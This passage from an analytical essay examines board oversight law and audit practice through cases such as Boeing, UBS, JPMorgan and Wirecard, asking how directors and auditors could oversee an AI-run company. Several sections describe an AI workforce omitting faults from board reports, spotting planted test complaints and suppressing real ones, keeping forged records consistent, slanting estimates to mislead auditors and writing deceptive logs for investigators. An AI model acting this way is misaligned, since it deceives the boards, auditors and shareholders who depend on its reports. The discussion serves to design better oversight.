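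Zurn (2021) found in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that Boeing's shareholders had adequately pleaded both branches. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and a former director said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. The audit committee handled risk in general but never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. The first crash was a warning that the directors allegedly ignored. Investigators established most of the facts only after the second crash.

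The suit settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to reform its board. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed their claims in August 2026. The table draws on the 2021 opinion and on Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

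| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | A committee that met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular process | On the agenda of every meeting |
| News of serious incidents | No formal route to the board | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Directors' backgrounds | Many from politics or finance | At least three with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety |
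| Ruling | Claim proceeds on both branches | Claim dismissed |

The directors could not have learned about the missing bolts through any of these reforms. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed four bolts to open the door plug while colleagues repaired some rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without replacing the bolts, recording the removal or arranging an inspection. There was no report for a manager to suppress, and federal accident investigators had to work out what had happened.

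Because the board now had a reporting system, the shareholders relied mainly on the second branch. They listed 95 pages of routine reports and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn replied that a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and that the harm must resemble what later happened. Reports of inexperienced workers described an ordinary business risk, and reports of debris left inside aircraft were unrelated to the bolts.

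Two other warnings were more closely related to the cause. The board's annual compliance reports disclosed that the FAA had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew whether any of the letters concerned records of removed parts. The directors also knew that some employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. Boeing had spent two years on training and analysis, and admitted in its 2023 report that this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The judge still considered the problem at most a "yellow flag" because management was working on it.

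The legal difference between the two cases therefore lies mostly in how much effort the board made. The legal test does not depend on whether the new system made aircraft safer, and the case is poor evidence of whether it did. The reforms do seem to have sped up the board's response. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and some of its members inspected the factory less than two weeks later, while Blue Bell's directors did nothing comparable.

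Court records also leave out the failures that good reporting prevented, because shareholders sue after disasters. Boeing's committee may have stopped other accidents, and many companies with silent boards may never have had a disaster. Four famous cases cannot show how often bad news reaches a board or how much a safety committee raises the chance that it will.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 ruling changed. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance to impose stricter liability on a company that reforms and then fails again, but the court did not do so. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says the decision reaffirmed existing law. Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represents Boeing and the directors, say the same in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.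 But *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, interprets the ruling as narrowing liability.

### A full reporting system can still mislead

An AI workforce could give any board the kind of safety reporting Boeing's board has, with a report at every meeting and an alert within the hour. If the reports left out a fault, the directors would not be acting in bad faith, because they could not consciously ignore a fault they had never heard of. They could pass the Caremark test while knowing as little about the danger as Blue Bell's directors did.

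The 2026 ruling also makes it useful to present each problem with a plan for solving it. At Boeing, people had to carry out the training and analysis that reassured the judge. An AI workforce can write a corrective plan for every item in the board pack in seconds, and a board that sees a remedy alongside each problem has less reason to intervene. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record how they deal with reported risks as they do so, but AI can write that record as easily as it writes minutes.

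There may also be no human below the board to hold responsible. At Blue Bell, managers knew about the tests, and the Supreme Court revived a claim against two of them as well as the claim against the board. If only AI systems had read the laboratory results, no human would have disregarded them.

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, thinks the existing test still works when directors use AI to monitor the company. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that directors do not have to understand how the models work, but must make a good-faith effort to validate the system, supervise it and periodically reconsider their reliance on it. He accepts that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that never appears. But he thinks signs that the monitoring is failing could count as red flags, such as a fall in the number of alerts or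 reports from regulators or whistleblowers of problems the system missed.

This is good advice for a careful board, but it would probably do little to compel a careless one. Directors who order a weak test, read the favourable result and file it have made an effort, and Delaware courts distinguish sharply between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty. Matera's account is also commentary, and a court could disagree with it.

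The board would also need someone independent of the AI workforce to run the test. In its "Gold Coin" programme, Boeing leaves objects in aircraft to see whether human inspectors find them. A board could have an outside firm submit 50 invented complaints about a dangerous fault and count how many the AI workforce reports. If it reported 45, the directors would know roughly how often it misses a fault by accident. But if the AI workforce recognised the invented complaints, it could report all 50 and still suppress real ones.

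Complaints from outside are harder for the workforce to control, and health officials did expose the problem at Blue Bell. But directors may learn little from an outside warning that reaches them only as a line in a compliance report, as happened with the FAA's letters to Boeing. If regulators' letters went straight to a director, without an AI summary, the board could compare them with what its own systems had reported. Directors would also find it much harder to claim later that they had not known what the letters said.

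A board can check only the systems it knows about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, say that most organisations already have AI agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge. They cite *Caremark* and *Marchand* to argue that directors ought to find out about them. They propose a legal registry of AI agents built on their own design, so they have some interest in presenting the problem as widespread. An inventory is still a sensible start, provided someone other than the agents compiles it.

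### What shareholders can see

Shareholders usually build a Caremark complaint from company records obtained under section 220 before they sue. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, observe that this remains common even though the claims seldom succeed. In the door-plug case, Zurn ruled that shareholders had to rely on section 220 records at the pleading stage and could not supplement them with documents from parallel lawsuits, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

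Delaware had already narrowed access to those records in March 2025. Shareholders with a proper purpose can now normally get only a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes, papers given to the board in connection with its decisions, and annual financial statements. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, shareholders must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential.

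The change makes it harder to show that managers knew something the board did not, because emails and test results are not on the list. In an AI-run corporation, the AI workforce would have written most of the listed documents for the directors. Its logs and discarded drafts might reveal what it had left out, but shareholders would struggle to prove that a log was essential without knowing what it contained.

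Shareholders could still compare the minutes with regulators' public findings. That comparison was damaging at Blue Bell because the minutes contained almost nothing about food safety. After the 2021 Boeing ruling, Weil (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could produce for shareholders. AI-written minutes would seldom have a gap like Blue Bell's. Directors kept their own, broader right to inspect the company's records after the 2025 changes, so a suspicious director has a much better chance than a shareholder of obtaining the logs.

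## Histories of bank boards and trading they did not understand

Banks measure their risks more closely than most companies do, and their directors receive regular figures on them. Yet UBS, the largest Swiss bank, wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely because of American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's own conclusion that UBS did not understand the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

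### What UBS's risk reports left out

UBS bundled mortgage bonds and similar securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided the income from each CDO into slices. The top slice, called "super senior", would lose money only after all the others had. It had the highest credit rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that few investors wanted it, so UBS kept it. Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes the bank's admission to its shareholders that it also bought $20.8 billion of these slices from other firms. By mid-2007 UBS held about $50 billion of them, and they became its largest single source of loss.

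For many of these holdings, the traders bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Past price movements suggested this would be enough, so the traders counted the holdings as fully hedged. The figures senior managers saw for the bank's mortgage exposure left out whatever the traders counted as hedged. A $10 billion holding with 3 per cent protection would therefore add nothing to the total. If it lost a fifth of its value, the protection would pay $300 million and UBS would lose the other $1.7 billion.

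UBS also relied on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95 per cent confidence, the bank expects to lose less than that on 95 days out of 100. VaR does not show how large the loss could be on the other five days. The table summarises the commission's findings on each measure.

| Measure | What it indicated | What it left out |
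|---|---|---|
| Net exposure | Little mortgage risk after hedging | Losses beyond the first few per cent |
| VaR | Almost no risk from super senior slices | The holdings themselves, which dropped out of key risk reports |
| Credit rating | The highest grade | How suddenly an AAA slice of a CDO can lose its protection |
| Stress tests | Losses the bank could bear | Harsher scenarios that the bank had discarded as unrealistic |
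| Ease of sale | Buyers within about a month | The chance that buyers would disappear |

These measures failed together because they all relied on the assumption that AAA securities were safe. If that was true, the hedges were sufficient, the VaR was right and buyers would always be available. A director who compared the reports, as the Centro judge recommended, would have found that they agreed.

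UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions but received it only after the crisis had begun. The bank's research analysts were publishing pessimistic material on the mortgage market and gave investors a presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

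The bank also began the approval process for the partly hedged trades only after it held the securities, so the reviewers faced what the commission called a fait accompli. If they had refused the hedge, the bank would have held the same securities with less protection.

UBS's directors had set ambitious targets for profit and growth while asking for little risk. The investment bank could borrow cheaply from within UBS, so even low-interest securities looked profitable if it held enough of them. Swissinfo reported that UBS's own inquiry criticised bonuses based on gross revenue, which did not formally take the quality of the earnings into account. An AI workforce told to increase revenue within a value-at-risk limit might well find the same trade, since the trade satisfied both instructions.

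The commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank or that risk controllers had knowingly ignored the danger. This is consistent with a mixture of honest error and badly chosen targets. However, the commission built on the bank's own inquiry, which did not try to establish individual responsibility, so the commission's findings about motive are less reliable than those about the reports.

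UBS responded mostly by replacing people and raising money. The bank dismissed several executives, its chairman, Marcel Ospel, resigned, and it asked shareholders for 15 billion Swiss francs. By then it could no longer sell most of the securities for close to what it had paid.

### Citigroup's expert directors

Citigroup had a board committee for this kind of risk. According to the shareholders who later sued, most of the directors sat on it and qualified as financial experts, and it met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The shareholders put Citigroup's exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, at about $55 billion, including $43 billion in super senior slices.

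Some of Citigroup's CDOs came with a "liquidity put", which let buyers sell them back to the bank at their original value. Citigroup would bear the loss if prices fell, but a list of the bank's assets would not have shown this risk because customers owned the securities.

Chandler (2009), the Delaware judge in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed all but one of the shareholders' claims. The shareholders had listed many warnings, including a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of mortgage lenders and the downgrading of mortgage bonds in July 2007. Chandler replied that these were public signs of a worsening market, and that at most they showed the directors had made bad business decisions, which falls well short of the bad faith a Caremark claim requires.

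Chandler distinguished fraud and crime from business risk. Directors must have a system that would alert them to fraud or crime, but courts will not hold them liable for misjudging a business risk, even if they are experts. He added that directors who could have foreseen the collapse could also have made money by betting on it. The surviving claim concerned the exit package for the chief executive, Charles Prince, which Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty in Connection* (2009) puts at $68 million.

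The opinion reveals little about what the directors actually read, because the shareholders did not explain how the reporting system fell short.

### Do directors with financial expertise do better?

An obvious remedy is to appoint directors who know more about finance. Hau and Thum (2009) tested this in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* by examining the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They scored each member on three indicators of education, six of financial experience and five of management experience, as they explained on VoxEU. Banks whose boards had less financial competence lost more in the crisis.

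State-owned banks lost roughly three times as much on average as private ones, according to INSEAD Knowledge, and the boards of private banks scored about three times as high on financial competence. Hau said that the state banks' board members typically had no financial background. But state ownership could have caused both the weak boards and the losses, for example if politicians also influenced what the banks invested in. With only 29 banks, it is hard to tell whether that happened or the weak boards caused the losses.

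Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found, however, that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier draft of the paper found that the link with poor performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

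Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. This is plausible because a bank's shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble, while its creditors and sometimes taxpayers share the losses from a failed one. They also report that their results were not driven by powerful chief executives choosing friendly experts to approve their plans.

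The German and American results can both be right. Adding some banking experience to a board that has none may prevent a bank from buying assets that none of its directors understand. American boards probably had that basic knowledge already, so extra experts may mainly have made them more comfortable with risk.

In a third study, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better, which the researchers attribute to overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards. These were small local banks, so the effect of expertise does not seem to depend only on whether a bank is German or American.

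Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, still favour more competent boards. They report that German boards have improved only slightly since the crisis, with public banks lagging behind, and they want supervisors to measure competence regularly. From the evidence as a whole, I expect expertise to improve a board's judgement of a report more reliably than it reduces the board's appetite for risk.

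A director who understands machine learning might likewise spot a nonsensical AI report, but might also approve riskier uses of AI because they feel able to judge them.

### How the London Whale's risk shrank on paper

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held the derivatives partly to protect against a downturn. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who was responsible for the largest trades, the "London Whale". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the net amount of debt the portfolio covered grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

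In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model that cut its reported risk by about half. The office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. The bank went back to the old model in May.

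The bank's own task force later found a mistake in a spreadsheet behind the new model. The spreadsheet measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, although the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average (105) gives 9.5 per cent, but dividing by the sum (210) gives 4.8 per cent.

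The error therefore halved the measured movement and would roughly halve a VaR calculated from it. If the traders then doubled the portfolio, VaR would return to its original level, and a director who read only that figure would think nothing had changed.

Other measures gave better warnings. In February one projected a loss of $6.3 billion, which a risk manager dismissed as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks in Big*. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The bank had the information it needed, but the people who received these warnings assumed the measures were wrong.

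The traders also made the losses look smaller. Dealers quote one price for buying a contract and another for selling it, and the office had usually valued its contracts near the midpoint. In early 2012 the traders began choosing more favourable prices within that range. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but the losses would have been $593 million at midpoint prices. The bank's controllers reviewed the end-of-March prices in May and accepted them.

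The task force found that the office had failed to report the problem to senior management and the board, according to the trade magazine CFO. The board's risk committee therefore had no timely warning from the people closest to the trades. An order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, records that on 10 May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion while declaring its disclosure controls effective.

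### Detection by the other side of the trade

Traders at other firms noticed the problem before JPMorgan's directors did. By the end of March they were talking about a "whale" whose trades were large enough to move prices, according to CERF, a Californian research centre. Some took the opposite side, expecting he would eventually have to sell. Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported on the trades in early April, and Dimon dismissed the matter as a "tempest in a teapot".

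The firms on the other side of the contracts also disputed JPMorgan's prices. Each party has to hand over collateral when a contract's value moves against it, so an overoptimistic price leads to a dispute over how much collateral is owed. These disputes reached $690 million in April. This check worked without anyone having to read or believe a report by the traders.

The office's managers ordered a halt to the trading in March, before the press reports, but the losses continued because the position was too large to sell quickly and other traders knew about it. Losses passed $6 billion by the end of the year, according to beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes as a Result of Lessons*, which reproduces a summary by the Federal Reserve's inspector general.

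In July, after examining emails and recorded calls, the bank lost confidence in the traders' prices and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Several executives left, and the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. The task force concluded that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force's view of Dimon matched what he had already concluded about himself. The Senate inquiry is better evidence on senior management's role, because the bank did not control it.

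### What changes when the traders are AI systems

An AI workforce would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. It could add up every mortgage holding at UBS in seconds, with and without the hedges, and test a spreadsheet formula before anyone used it. But the same workforce would also build the risk models, run them and explain why a new one was better. A board could require the old and new models to run side by side for several months and have someone outside the workforce report the difference. At JPMorgan, that comparison would have shown $129 million under the old model and $67 million under the new one.

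Few companies have counterparties who check their prices every day. A manufacturer's customers may take years to discover that a part wears out early, and they will not see internal forecasts. Even JPMorgan's counterparties had no duty to tell its board what they knew, and some stood to profit by keeping quiet. A board that wants this kind of check on an AI workforce may have to pay for it, for instance by selling a small share of an asset to an outside buyer to find out what the asset is worth.

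The comparison between banks and AI-run corporations is weakest after a problem has been detected. Investigators could question JPMorgan's traders and managers separately, and those people had reasons to contradict one another. They had also talked frankly on recorded phone lines. AI systems might leave more complete logs, but systems with goals of their own could write those logs to mislead investigators.

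The bank could also dismiss its traders and claw back their pay. American prosecutors charged two of them but dropped the case in 2017. Such threats may not deter an AI system. JPMorgan also had other traders who could value the portfolio independently and sell it off. If a company's only experts on a position are copies of the system that built it, the board would have to find that expertise elsewhere while the losses grew.

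## Audits and certifications when AI keeps the records

Every listed company must hire an accounting firm to carry out an external audit once a year. The firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud big enough to affect an investor's decisions. In the United States, the chief executive and the chief financial officer also sign statements vouching for the accounts. An AI workforce could weaken both safeguards, because auditors and executives depend heavily on the company's own records and on explanations from whoever keeps them.

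### How an external audit works

Auditors start with a risk assessment. They learn how the company makes money and decide which figures are most likely to be wrong. Revenue usually gets close attention, because managers' bonuses often depend on it. The auditors then test internal controls, such as a rule that the employee who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment. If the controls work, the auditors can examine fewer individual transactions.

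Auditing textbooks express this trade-off as

AR = IR × CR × DR.

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. It is the product of inherent risk (the chance that a figure would be wrong if there were no controls), control risk (the chance that the controls would miss the error) and detection risk (the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too). An auditor who accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent, and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 25 per cent, can use tests that miss an error a quarter of the time (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05). If the controls are in fact worthless, control risk is 100 per cent and the true audit risk is 20 per cent. An AI workforce could cause the auditor to underestimate control risk in this way by writing convincing logs of controls that do not work.

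The auditor's own tests usually involve sampling. Suppose customers owe a company €100 million and a €5 million error would be material. The auditor can pick 60 of those euros at random and examine the invoice each one belongs to, so large invoices are more likely to come up. If €5 million of the debt is invented, the chance that the sample misses all of it is about 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 60). This assumes that the auditor always recognises an invented invoice. If the auditor accepts forged paperwork nine times out of ten, the chance of finding the fraud falls from about 95 per cent to about 26 per cent.

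Auditors therefore look for evidence outside the company as well. They ask banks to confirm balances and customers to confirm what they owe, and they attend stock counts. Auditing standards generally treat outside evidence as more reliable than the company's own documents, especially if the auditor obtains it directly.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, entered the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. It reported large profits from payments that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed for it. The cash from this business was supposed to be in bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard.

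EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, ending with those for 2018. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not obtained account information directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard itself and from a trustee, whose papers looked like outside evidence.

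The newspaper had been publishing allegations of false accounting since early 2019, with help from a whistleblower. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers, commissioned a special audit from another large firm, KPMG. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify about €1 billion of the cash. By then the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents bearing their names were false. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

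The banks' answers settled a question that years of paperwork had hidden. EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and collusion on that scale does make an audit harder. The German audit regulator still found that EY had breached its duties. In 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of listed and other public-interest companies. The supervisory board's special audit helped expose the fraud, but too late to save the company.

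### When AI writes the ledger and the explanations

Wirecard's fraud needed people to forge documents, give consistent accounts and stay silent. Auditors can catch such people through small contradictions, such as a delivery note dated before the order. An AI workforce that wrote the order, the delivery note, the invoice and the ledger entry could keep thousands of false documents consistent. COSO, a group of five American accounting and finance associations, publishes a framework that many companies use to assess their internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists synthetic records among the new fraud risks.

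AI agents have already inflated revenue in some tests. Records can also be false by accident, as when the British Post Office's Horizon software showed shortfalls at branches that had lost no money.

The table gives examples of evidence that an AI workforce could write and evidence that an auditor could get without relying on that workforce. The examples are inferences from how audits work today.

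| Figure in the accounts | Evidence the AI workforce could write | Evidence from outside | What the outside evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Ledger entries, copies of bank statements | The bank's direct reply to the auditor | Debts to a bank that nobody thought to ask |
| Sales | Orders, invoices, delivery notes | Customers' replies and payments | A side agreement to take the goods back |
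| Stock | Warehouse records | A count by the auditor | Goods that nobody wants to buy |
| Money owed to suppliers | A list of unpaid bills | Suppliers' own statements | A supplier missing from the list |
| Future warranty costs | A forecast and the data behind it | An independent engineer's estimate | Faults that have not appeared yet |

Auditors have the strongest outside evidence for cash and the weakest for forecasts, so an AI workforce that wanted to mislead them would do better to slant an estimate than to invent a bank balance.

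An audit also covers only the accounts. General Motors could have reported its revenue accurately while its engineers ignored a deadly switch. Similarly, an AI workforce could keep perfect books while steering the company away from what its owners wanted.

AI also makes controls harder to test. An ordinary program gives the same answer to the same input, so an auditor can often test an automated control once and rely on it until someone changes the program. A language model may answer the same input differently the second time, and its provider can update it between audits. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* warns that a "set-and-forget" approach to monitoring does not work.

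In an AI-run corporation, copies of one model might answer all the auditor's questions, and the auditor's own tools might run on that model too. If the company's AI misread 500 of 10,000 contracts, an auditor's model with the same 5 per cent error rate but independent mistakes would miss about 25 of those 500 errors. An identical model given the same contracts and question might miss nearly all of them. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, the British audit regulator, says a different model may catch errors the first one misses because its abilities and biases differ. The FRC thinks even the same model can usefully review its own work if the auditor gives it different priorities. That should help with careless mistakes, but much less with a goal that both copies share.

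The FRC also gives the example of an audit tool that assesses each of a company's controls separately and then combines the results. The tool may overrate the whole system because nobody has instructed it to look for weaknesses that the controls share. In an AI-run corporation, dozens of controls could share a weakness in the model that operates them.

### What audit regulators now require

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that most countries outside the United States use or adapt. In August 2026, it proposed changes to its standards on evidence and on how auditors respond to risk (IAASB, 2026). AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate, rather than just consider, whether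 information is reliable. They would assess whichever of these attributes mattered in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.

The IAASB would also delete guidance that refers to accepting records and documents as genuine. This change would suit audits of a company whose AI can produce any document in seconds, although auditors would not have to consider whether every record is authentic.

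Another proposal, from the IAASB, could make an AI-run corporation harder to audit well. Auditors must currently do some direct testing of every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low the risk. The proposal would drop this rule and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in narrow circumstances. They could not do this for significant risks, and they would have to check afterwards whether they had enough evidence. An auditor who considered routine AI bookkeeping low-risk might therefore test only controls that the same AI systems operated, while one who recognised the AI workforce itself as a significant risk would still test the figures.

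None of this will take effect soon. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027, and they would apply to financial years starting about 18 months later. The IAASB is separately revising its standard on outside confirmations, the kind of evidence that mattered most at Wirecard, with a target of early 2028. It has also prepared four guides on auditors' own AI tools, which add no requirements. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) argues that non-binding guidance is quicker to produce and easier to update.

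In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. PCAOB (2025) gives examples to help auditors apply a new requirement to consider whether electronic information that a company received from outsiders is reliable. Someone at the company could have altered it before the auditor saw it. The requirement addresses part of the Wirecard problem, since the reliability of a copy of a bank statement depends on how it reached the auditor.

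The PCAOB has moved more slowly on AI itself. It has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the agency had fallen behind, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The Trump administration installed new leaders in February 2026, and they then received dozens of letters urging them to make AI a priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

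Britain has the most detailed guidance. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest audit firms approve their automated tools. *Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight*, from Scottish Financial News, reports that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality and mostly tracked usage for licensing purposes. In March 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. Under the guidance, firms should test each tool for its intended use and consider testing it again after a significant update. Firms usually cannot inspect the data used to train a model, so they may need to test its outputs more thoroughly. Human auditors remain accountable for the result.

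The FRC's guidance and the IAASB's guides deal with auditors' own use of AI. Auditing a client whose books, controls and explanations all come from AI is a different problem, and so far auditors have to apply general rules on evidence.

### Testing every transaction

AI could also make audits much better, because an auditor with AI tools can examine every transaction instead of a sample. HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion between 1996 and 2002. Its accountants knew that the auditors concentrated on entries above a certain size, reportedly $5,000, so they kept many false entries below it. A tool that read the whole ledger could have spotted thousands of entries just under that size.

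The PCAOB's technology group recommended in 2024 that the regulator support automated audits and test new tools in the field, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). The FRC accepts that a tool with a higher error rate may be worth using if it reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. But it cautions that testing every transaction may reveal less about each one than traditional work on a sample.

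Checking a large ledger would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 entries out of a million are false, and a tool flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It will flag about 10,400 entries, of which only 450 are false. Someone then has to investigate them, and if the auditor asks the AI workforce to explain each one, it could provide plausible explanations for them all within hours.

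*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI could do an auditor's job. The researchers took 371 financial statements from large listed companies and used GPT-4 to generate matching transactions and insert errors, such as a missing row or a debt listed as an asset. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then had to judge whether a statement was correct, find the error, explain it, cite the accounting standard and repair the table. The figures below are for statements with a single error.

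| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 76% | 90% |
| Find the wrong entry | 42% | 74% |
| Cite the right standard at the first attempt | 14% | 26% |
| Complete every step | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Neither model wrongly rejected a correct statement. Both models are now several generations old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Testing newer models the same way would still leave a limitation, because the models received a list of transactions that was true by definition and only had to check whether the statement matched it. In an AI-run corporation, the list itself might be false. GPT-4 had also created the errors it searched for, which may have made some of them easier for it to recognise.

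Auditors would gain more from using AI to gather outside evidence on a larger scale than from using it to read every ledger entry. Reading every entry would not have exposed Wirecard's missing cash if the ledger agreed with the trustee's papers. An auditor who now writes to 60 customers could write to all 50,000, compare their replies with the ledger and follow up the differences. Some customers' AI systems would write the replies, but those systems would use different records and would usually have no reason to protect the company.

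### What executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Chief executives had claimed not to know what was in their companies' accounts, and the Act made them personally certify those accounts. These are its main provisions on certification and control.

| Section | Who acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
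| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | Certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls and told the auditor about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers |
| 906 | The same two people | Certify that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances; up to 10 years in prison for a knowingly false certificate and 20 for a wilful one |
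| 404(a) | Management, every year | Assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep its accounts reliable |
| 404(b) | The external auditor, every year | Give a separate opinion on those controls; smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt |

Research gives the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moderate support. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies. Financial reporting seemed to improve after 2002, but the review could not determine how much of this was due to the Act, partly because so much else changed at the same time. Iliev (2010) came closer to isolating the effect of section 404 by comparing small companies on either side of its size limit. Complying made companies' reported earnings more cautious but reduced their market value.

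Rice and Weber (2012) found that only a minority of companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls had admitted the weakness beforehand. Outside checks seem to help. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from the outside audit of controls required by section 404(b) saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because weaknesses went unrepaired. A small AI-run corporation that listed its shares would probably be exempt too, though it would need an outside opinion on its controls more than most companies do.

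### Signing when there are no managers

No chief executive of a large company can check the accounts alone. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, which the Act does not require. Before the two executives sign, division heads and finance managers sign similar statements about their own areas, often after collecting statements from the people below them. If ten division heads and 20 managers under each of them sign, the chief executive is relying on 210 other signatures.

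Each of these people knows something about the figures and has something to lose by lying, so one of them may refuse. Weston Smith, HealthSouth's finance chief, balked at certifying its accounts in August 2002. He gave in and signed, but in March 2003 he went to prosecutors, and the fraud came out.

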